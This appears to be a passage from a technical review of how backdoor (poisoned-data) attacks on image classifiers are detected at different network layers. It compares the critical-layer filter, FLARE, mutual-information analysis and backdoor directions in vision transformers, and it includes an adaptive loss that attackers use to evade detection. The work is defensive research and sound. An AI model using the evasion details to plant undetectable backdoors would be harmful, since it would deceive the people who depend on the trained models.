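Layer 8 was best for both attacks, although the layer of interest was 9 for WaNet and 8 for the input-aware attack. The last residual block, which is the usual choice, was almost as good for the input-aware attack, but filtering there would have missed about 40% of the poisoned images for WaNet. The three-layer sum also did worse on WaNet than layer 8 alone, because it includes layers where the difference is weaker. But a defender can't know beforehand that layer 8 is best, and the sum protects against choosing a bad single layer.

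The rule for locating the critical layer has one known exception, WaNet on GTSRB, where the largest gap fell outside the three selected layers. The filter still caught every poisoned image because the gap within those layers was wide enough.

### Why the gap closes again

Jebreel and colleagues explain the peak by the order in which images move towards the target class. In the first half of the network, poisoned and benign images have fairly similar averages. In the second half, where layers tend to be class-specific, real speed-limit signs begin to line up with their class average. Poisoned stop signs lag behind because the trigger has not yet taken effect, so the gap widens. Once it does, they also move towards the target class and the gap narrows. For BadNets on GTSRB, the two groups were close together by the last layer before the classifier.

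Poisoned images have to converge to some degree with clean images of the target class by the output, because the network gave every poisoned image in the analysis the target label. That is why layer 10 was almost useless in the table. The convergence can start earlier because training pushes images with the same label together in late layers (neural collapse is the extreme case), and the poisoned training images also carried the target label.

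The curves behind this account are averages over many images. They show that poisoned images approach the target class later than benign ones, but not which operation moves them. A more direct test would be to remove the trigger's features at one layer at a time and measure where the label changes back.

An attacker who knows about the gap can try to close it. Jebreel and colleagues trained networks to minimise

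(1 − β) × (ordinary loss) + β × (cosine distance between poisoned images and the target class average)

where the distance term covers each layer and β controls how much it counts. They used BadNets on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time at each setting in the table:

| β | Benign accuracy (%) | Caught by activation clustering (%) | Caught by the critical-layer filter (%) |
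|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.45 | 99.52 | 99.38 |
| 0.7 | 92.65 | 45.69 | 97.43 |
| 0.9 | 90.33 | 26.22 | 94.20 |
| 0.91 | 79.97 | 23.81 | 24.20 |

Activation clustering lost more than half of its detections before benign accuracy fell. Defeating the critical-layer filter lowered accuracy by more than eleven points, which a user might notice. Yang and colleagues hid triggers another way, building them from the target class's own features, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they measured the resulting overlap only at the last convolutional layer, so the critical-layer filter might still detect a difference at an earlier one.

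### Which benign images to compare with

A poisoned image can differ from most benign images and still look like a typical member of the target class. The small network used earlier to show how a trigger can merge with its target class makes this easy to calculate. Its first layer has the units b (speed-limit sign) and t (yellow square), and the next has only ReLU(b + t). Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of sign, and every benign sign other than a speed-limit sign has b = t = 0. The distances from a poisoned stop sign are then:

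| Layer | To the average of all benign signs | To the average speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| b and t | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| ReLU(b + t) | 0.90 | 0 |

The poisoned sign stands out from benign signs in general about equally well at both layers, but it can be distinguished from speed-limit signs only at the earlier of the two.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) models the activations of a poisoned image as f(x) + δ, where f(x) is what the image would produce without the trigger and δ is the shift the trigger causes. The size of δ is the distance between the poisoned image and its benign version. An image with a large shift can still be close to the target class, because the shift may be what moves the image there. In the network above, the size of δ at the second layer is 1, which is also the distance between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign.

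This helps explain why FeatureRE works best at the last convolutional layer while the critical-layer filter often works best earlier. The plots that Wang and colleagues used to support FeatureRE compare poisoned images with benign images in general, and FeatureRE's search does not require the trigger to remain distinct from the target class. The critical-layer filter compares each image with the class the network assigned it, so it cannot distinguish poisoned images from benign images of the target class when their features converge.

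The comparison group does not explain every disagreement about depth. Like Jebreel and colleagues, Yang and colleagues compared poisoned images with the target class, but they found the widest gap at the last convolutional layer. However, they measured only every fourth layer and skipped the 15th, where the block that worked best for Jebreel and colleagues ends. They also used only some of each layer's activations, so the two measures may not peak at the same layer.

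Poisoned images may also stay close to their source class even near the end of a network. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. In the last hidden layer, the poisoned images formed a cluster near the benign 4s, 5s and 6s. Comparing them with the target class at that layer would easily expose them, but comparing them with all benign images might not, because some of those images are their closest neighbours. In BadNets on GTSRB, by contrast, the poisoned images had moved almost all the way to the target class.

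Any comparison also depends on which activations it includes. *UNIT* (2024) reports that newer attacks can reduce the separation between clean and poisoned images across a whole layer, but that the 1% of units most important to the backdoor in a network's 12th layer still responded very differently to the two groups. A similarity computed over the whole layer could dilute this difference. However, *UNIT* compared poisoned images with clean images in general, so the same units might respond just as strongly to benign images of the target class.

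## Why the separating layer changes

No single layer separates poisoned from benign images under every attack. The best layer depends on the trigger, the labels the attacker gives the poisoned images, and the network. Even at a fixed layer, the separation changes during training. The critical-layer filter therefore chooses three layers for each network. FLARE, which Hou and colleagues first posted in November 2024, instead uses every hidden layer.

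### Reading every hidden layer

FLARE is a method for detecting poisoned images in a training set so that the defender can remove them before training the final network. The defender first trains a network on the suspect images, then records its activations for each image. In the ResNet-18 that researchers usually use for CIFAR-10, the 17 convolutional layers on the main path output 557,056 activations per image, or about 28 billion for the 50,000 training images.

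FLARE keeps only abnormal activations. It uses the statistics stored in the network's batch normalisation layers to put the channels on a common scale, then takes one unusually large or small value from each channel. Those 17 layers yield 3,904 numbers per image.

The common scale matters because activations differ in size between layers. Suppose a trigger makes one unit output 5, when its average is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.5. A change of background makes another unit output 35, when its average is 20 and its standard deviation is 10. The raw changes are 3 and 15, so the background would dominate any distance between images. Measured in standard deviations, the changes are 6 and 1.5, so the trigger has the larger effect. Keeping an extreme value also preserves the response to a small patch, which averaging over a channel would dilute.

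FLARE joins the values from all layers into one list per image and divides the dataset into two clusters. However, the clearest grouping in late layers may be by class, which would not help find poisoned images. FLARE therefore searches for a subspace of the combined representation in which the whole dataset divides well into two. It labels the more stable cluster as poisoned, because poisoned images share a trigger while benign images vary in many ways. Roughly, a stable cluster stays together as the standard for membership tightens.

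Activation clustering examines the images under one label at a time, so if an attacker spreads 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images evenly over ten labels, it has only 500 of them to work with in each label. FLARE can treat all 5,000 as one group.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks, including some with a single target class, some with a different target for each class, and some meant only to cause a wrong answer. They found it effective against all three kinds, with an overhead of about 180 seconds. The developers ran these tests themselves, and FeatureRE's results fell considerably when another group repeated its tests.

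### BadNets, WaNet and the trouble with plots

Hou and colleagues compared BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned, and found that poisoned images separated from benign ones at different layers depending on the attack. A defender who chose a layer by studying BadNets could therefore miss WaNet, which is part of the case for reading every layer.

Evidence of this kind often comes from t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. For each image i, t-SNE converts distances to the other images into probabilities:

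p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)²/2σᵢ²)

This formula is nearly the same as the one used in the soft nearest neighbour loss, but it has a separate scale σᵢ for each image. The method then arranges points on a page so that their distances give similar probabilities.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the strength of a separation cannot be read from a t-SNE plot. t-SNE computes the probability that two points are neighbours as a fraction, with exponentials of squared distances in the numerator and denominator. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the set of plots that t-SNE can produce stay the same.

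For example, suppose all squared distances are 1 within each of two clusters and 100 between them. The distances are 1 and 10, so the silhouette score is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.499 and lowers the silhouette score to about 0.005. A t-SNE plot could look identical in both cases. The order of each point's neighbours is the same, but the difference between the two distances is now very small relative to the distances within each cluster.

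t-SNE can also hide real structure. Bergam and colleagues made two clusters disappear from a plot by adding a single point to the data, and found that the method often draws distant outliers inside the main groups. A few poisoned images that lie far from everything else could be hidden this way. Earlier theory guarantees that sufficiently well-separated clusters remain visible, but a wider gap in one layer's plot does not establish that the clusters are farther apart in the layer itself.

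Detection rates are better evidence that the layer matters. In the layer-by-layer tests described earlier, the critical-layer filter caught most images from the input-aware attack at two layers where it caught almost none from WaNet.

### When the trigger does not determine the label

Many methods for cleaning a training set assume that a network learns the link between a trigger and its label more easily than it learns benign features. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes a defence that uses this assumption directly, dividing a dataset into clean and polluted pools by training loss. Hou and colleagues argue that the assumption holds less well when an attack has many target labels.

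In the two-sign classifier used earlier, b marks a speed-limit sign and t marks the yellow square. With a single target class, the network should output "speed limit" if either b or t is 1. The boundary b + t = 0.5 separates these inputs from the rest, so the network does not need to detect the sign when the square is present.

Now suppose the attacker swaps the labels, so that the square makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs and vice versa. This is a small version of an all-to-all attack, in which each class has its own target.

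| Sign | b | t | Label with one target | Label after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| Speed limit | 1 | 0 | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| Stop with square | 0 | 1 | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| Speed limit with square | 1 | 1 | Speed limit | Stop |

No straight line can produce the labels in the last column. The network needs a further nonlinear step that combines the square with which sign it is, so it has to learn the benign distinction before it can use the trigger. With ten equally common classes, knowing only that an image contains the trigger would not help predict its label.

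Untargeted attacks can remove even this more complicated rule. If the attacker gives each poisoned image a random wrong label, images with the same trigger produce conflicting weight updates, much like the randomly labelled images that networks memorise late in training. A defence that flags images the network learns unusually fast could then miss the poisoned ones.

The labelling rule may also affect where the separation appears. An early layer can respond to the yellow square the same way whatever the image's label, so poisoned images from every class might form one group there. Later layers must map those images to different labels, which tends to break up the group. This account fits FLARE's design, but the toy network only illustrates the mechanism and does not show that it occurs in a real network.

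### Following one layer through training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, posted in November 2025, kept the layer fixed and followed it over time. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At selected points during 120 passes through the data, they estimated two quantities at the last hidden layer:

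I(X; T) and I(T; Ŷ)

X is the image, T is the layer's activations, and Ŷ is the network's predicted probabilities. I(X; T) measures how much information the layer retains about the image, and Liu and colleagues treat I(T; Ŷ) as an indicator of the network's confidence. They computed both separately for poisoned images, benign images of the target class, and images of other classes.

I(X; T) would be uninformative in an ordinary network. If 5,000 different images produce 5,000 different activations, its value is ln 5,000 = 8.5, however similar those activations are. Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks with random noise added to the activations, so that very close ones become indistinguishable. If the images then fall into four distinct groups of equal size and the noise hides all differences within each group, I(X; T) drops to ln 4 = 1.4. A drawback is that these networks differ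 from those a defender would normally inspect.

They sampled four phases: early learning, a transition as I(X; T) peaks, a phase in which the layer discards information, and final convergence. The trigger types behaved differently with 10% of the training images poisoned, or 25% of the target class for the label-consistent attack:

| Attack | I(X; T) for poisoned images late in training | Poisoned images in t-SNE plots |
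|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Higher than for benign classes | Form a separate cluster early, which later subdivides |
| Blended | Close to zero | Form a small cluster apart from the target class |
| WaNet | Lower than early in training, but above Blended | Mix with benign images at first, then form a loose cluster |
| Label-consistent | Lower than for benign images | Scatter at first, then merge with the target class |

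Liu and colleagues suggest that the BadNets result occurs because the layer encodes both the patch and the original content. The blended pattern covers the whole image and damages that content, so the network keeps little besides the trigger. WaNet leaves most of the content intact. Their explanation of the label-consistent attack is less clear, because they describe I(X; T) for its poisoned images as low in one analysis and rising in another.

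If the plots are a fair guide, a filter at this layer could find BadNets images early in training but WaNet images only later, when label-consistent images could be harder to find. The poisoning rate also matters. At 1%, I(X; T) fell almost to zero for both WaNet and Blended, and the target class as a whole looked much like any other. BadNets images were also harder to distinguish from benign ones in VGG-16 than in ResNet-18.

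However, mutual information does not measure separation. If all poisoned activations move the same distance in the same direction, I(X; T) within that group stays the same, even if this takes the group far from the target class. A value near zero for Blended means that the poisoned images have become almost indistinguishable from one another, but they can still be easy to distinguish from real members of the target class.

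This limits the stealth score that Liu and colleagues propose, which averages the differences in mutual information between the target class and the others. A low score is supposed to mean a stealthy attack. BadNets scored 0.28 on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, while the other five attacks scored between 0.40 and 0.55. Liu and colleagues conclude that BadNets integrates smoothly into the network, yet in their own plots its poisoned images remain a separate cluster. (The label-consistent attack scored slightly lower than BadNets at the lower poisoning rate and on SVHN.)

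The estimates also cannot show where the network loses information. Earlier layers hold at least as much information about the image as the last one, so the network might lose the content of a blended image just before the end or much sooner. Estimating I(X; T) at every layer would distinguish these cases.

### A contrast from vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) followed triggers through every layer of a different architecture, the vision transformer. This architecture cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The tokens exchange information in each successive block. An additional class token collects information from the whole image, and the classifier uses its final value.

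For each layer l, the researchers took pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and averaged the differences in activation:

r(l) = average of [activations with the trigger − activations without it]

They then added r(l) to the activations of clean images, or subtracted it from those of poisoned images, and let the remaining layers compute a label. This tests whether the network uses the direction, which decoding alone cannot establish. The table gives averages over 33 networks in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. For each network, the researchers used the layer where the combined effect of adding and subtracting the direction increased most from the previous layer.

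| Intervention | Result | Class token only (%) | All tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to clean images | Network gives the target label | 67.6 | 93.7 |
| Subtract it from poisoned images | Network gives the original label | 21.3 | 53.8 |

The researchers also removed the direction from the weights. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens with

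W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This stops those matrices from writing along r̂. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while benign accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. In most of these networks, then, one direction carried nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The exception was Blended on CIFAR-100, which still succeeded 53.9% of the time with 5% of the training images poisoned.

Adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers for BadNets and other triggers with a fixed pattern. This is unsurprising, because adding the average effect of a fixed patch so early is close to pasting the patch into the image. A single fixed direction was less effective in those layers for triggers that vary from image to image.

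Steering the class token shows more clearly when the network has gathered the evidence. It had little effect in early layers, then the effect rose sharply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack, which make small changes throughout the image, than for fixed triggers such as patches. For ISSBA, it came at the fifth or sixth of twelve layers on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a transformer can detect such small changes in each token separately, whereas a fixed pattern requires detectors for particular positions. The rise also came earlier for WaNet than for BadNets in two other transformer designs.

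The division seems to depend on both a trigger's size and whether its pattern stays the same from image to image. Blended covers the whole image, but its pattern is fixed, and the researchers group it with the patches.

Of the three studies, FLARE and the work on mutual information tested convolutional networks, while Karayalçin and colleagues tested only transformers. Their results may not carry over to convolutional networks, which have no class token that can gather information from the whole image in an early block. A convolutional network's units respond to small windows that widen with depth, and global average pooling combines all positions only at the end. The closest convolutional experiment described so far is FeatureRE's reversal of the activations under its mask, which did not disable every attack.

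These interventions require knowledge of the trigger, which an ordinary defender lacks. The researchers also tried a detector that needs only the network's weights. It takes about a minute per network and readily detects WaNet and BppAttack, but it fails on patch triggers.

### One layer, a few or all

Using more layers protects a defender against choosing a bad one, but it also adds layers where poisoned and benign images look alike. Suppose a poisoned image lies 3 standard deviations from the benign average at one layer and exactly at the average everywhere else. If the layers vary independently, adding up scores from L of them multiplies the standard deviation by √L and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap is then 3/√3 = 1.7 standard deviations with three layers, and 3/√17 = 0.7 with 17. But if the image lies 3 standard deviations from the average at each of three adjacent layers, the gap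 in their sum is 9/√3 = 5.2 standard deviations.

Flagging an image whenever any layer looks unusual avoids this dilution but raises the false alarm rate. If each layer independently flags 1% of benign images, three layers together flag about 3% and 17 flag about 16%. Activations in neighbouring layers are correlated, so both effects should be smaller in practice. Dilution and false alarms still explain why the critical-layer filter adds up only adjacent layers and why FLARE searches for a useful subspace.

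| Layers read | Activations per CIFAR-10 image in ResNet-18 | What the defender needs | Likely source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, as in activation clustering | 8,192 in the last convolutional layer, or 512 after averaging | The training set and a good choice of layer | Clean classes that split into two groups |
| Three blocks, as in the critical-layer filter | 32,768 or 40,960, depending on the blocks chosen | Benign images of each class | Unusual benign images, or too few for a reliable average |
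| All 17, as in FLARE | 557,056, or 3,904 after reduction | The training set | Benign images that form the more stable cluster |

Computing the activations takes about the same time in every case, because an image has to pass through the earlier layers to reach the last one. The extra time goes to storing and clustering the activations. An overhead of 180 seconds is small for a defender who cleans a dataset once, and training the initial network probably takes much longer.

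The number of layers alone does not determine the false alarm rate. When Jebreel and colleagues moved three filters to better layers, the filters caught far more poisoned images with little change in false alarms. The grouping method also matters. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGE* that methods that rely on clustering or outliers without any verified images tend to discard a lot of clean data.

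Verified images bring a different risk, since some may be poisoned. Han and colleagues cite tests in which five defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. One failed with a single poisoned image among 100. Professional inspectors in the same research missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels matched their content. Han and colleagues do not name the critical-layer filter among these defences, and it may be less fragile. One poisoned image among 100 moves a class average by only a hundredth of the distance between that image and the average of the other 99. A larger share would move the average further towards the images the filter is meant to catch.

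Attackers can also design backdoors to reduce separation in activation space, so reading more layers is no guarantee of finding one.

The choice depends largely on what the defender has. Someone with the whole training set and no trusted images can use FLARE, provided the poisoned images form the more stable cluster. Someone who receives a finished network and has some benign images can check new inputs at a few adjacent layers, but can't clean the training data. Using a single layer makes sense mainly when earlier tests on the same architecture and kind of attack have shown which layer to use.
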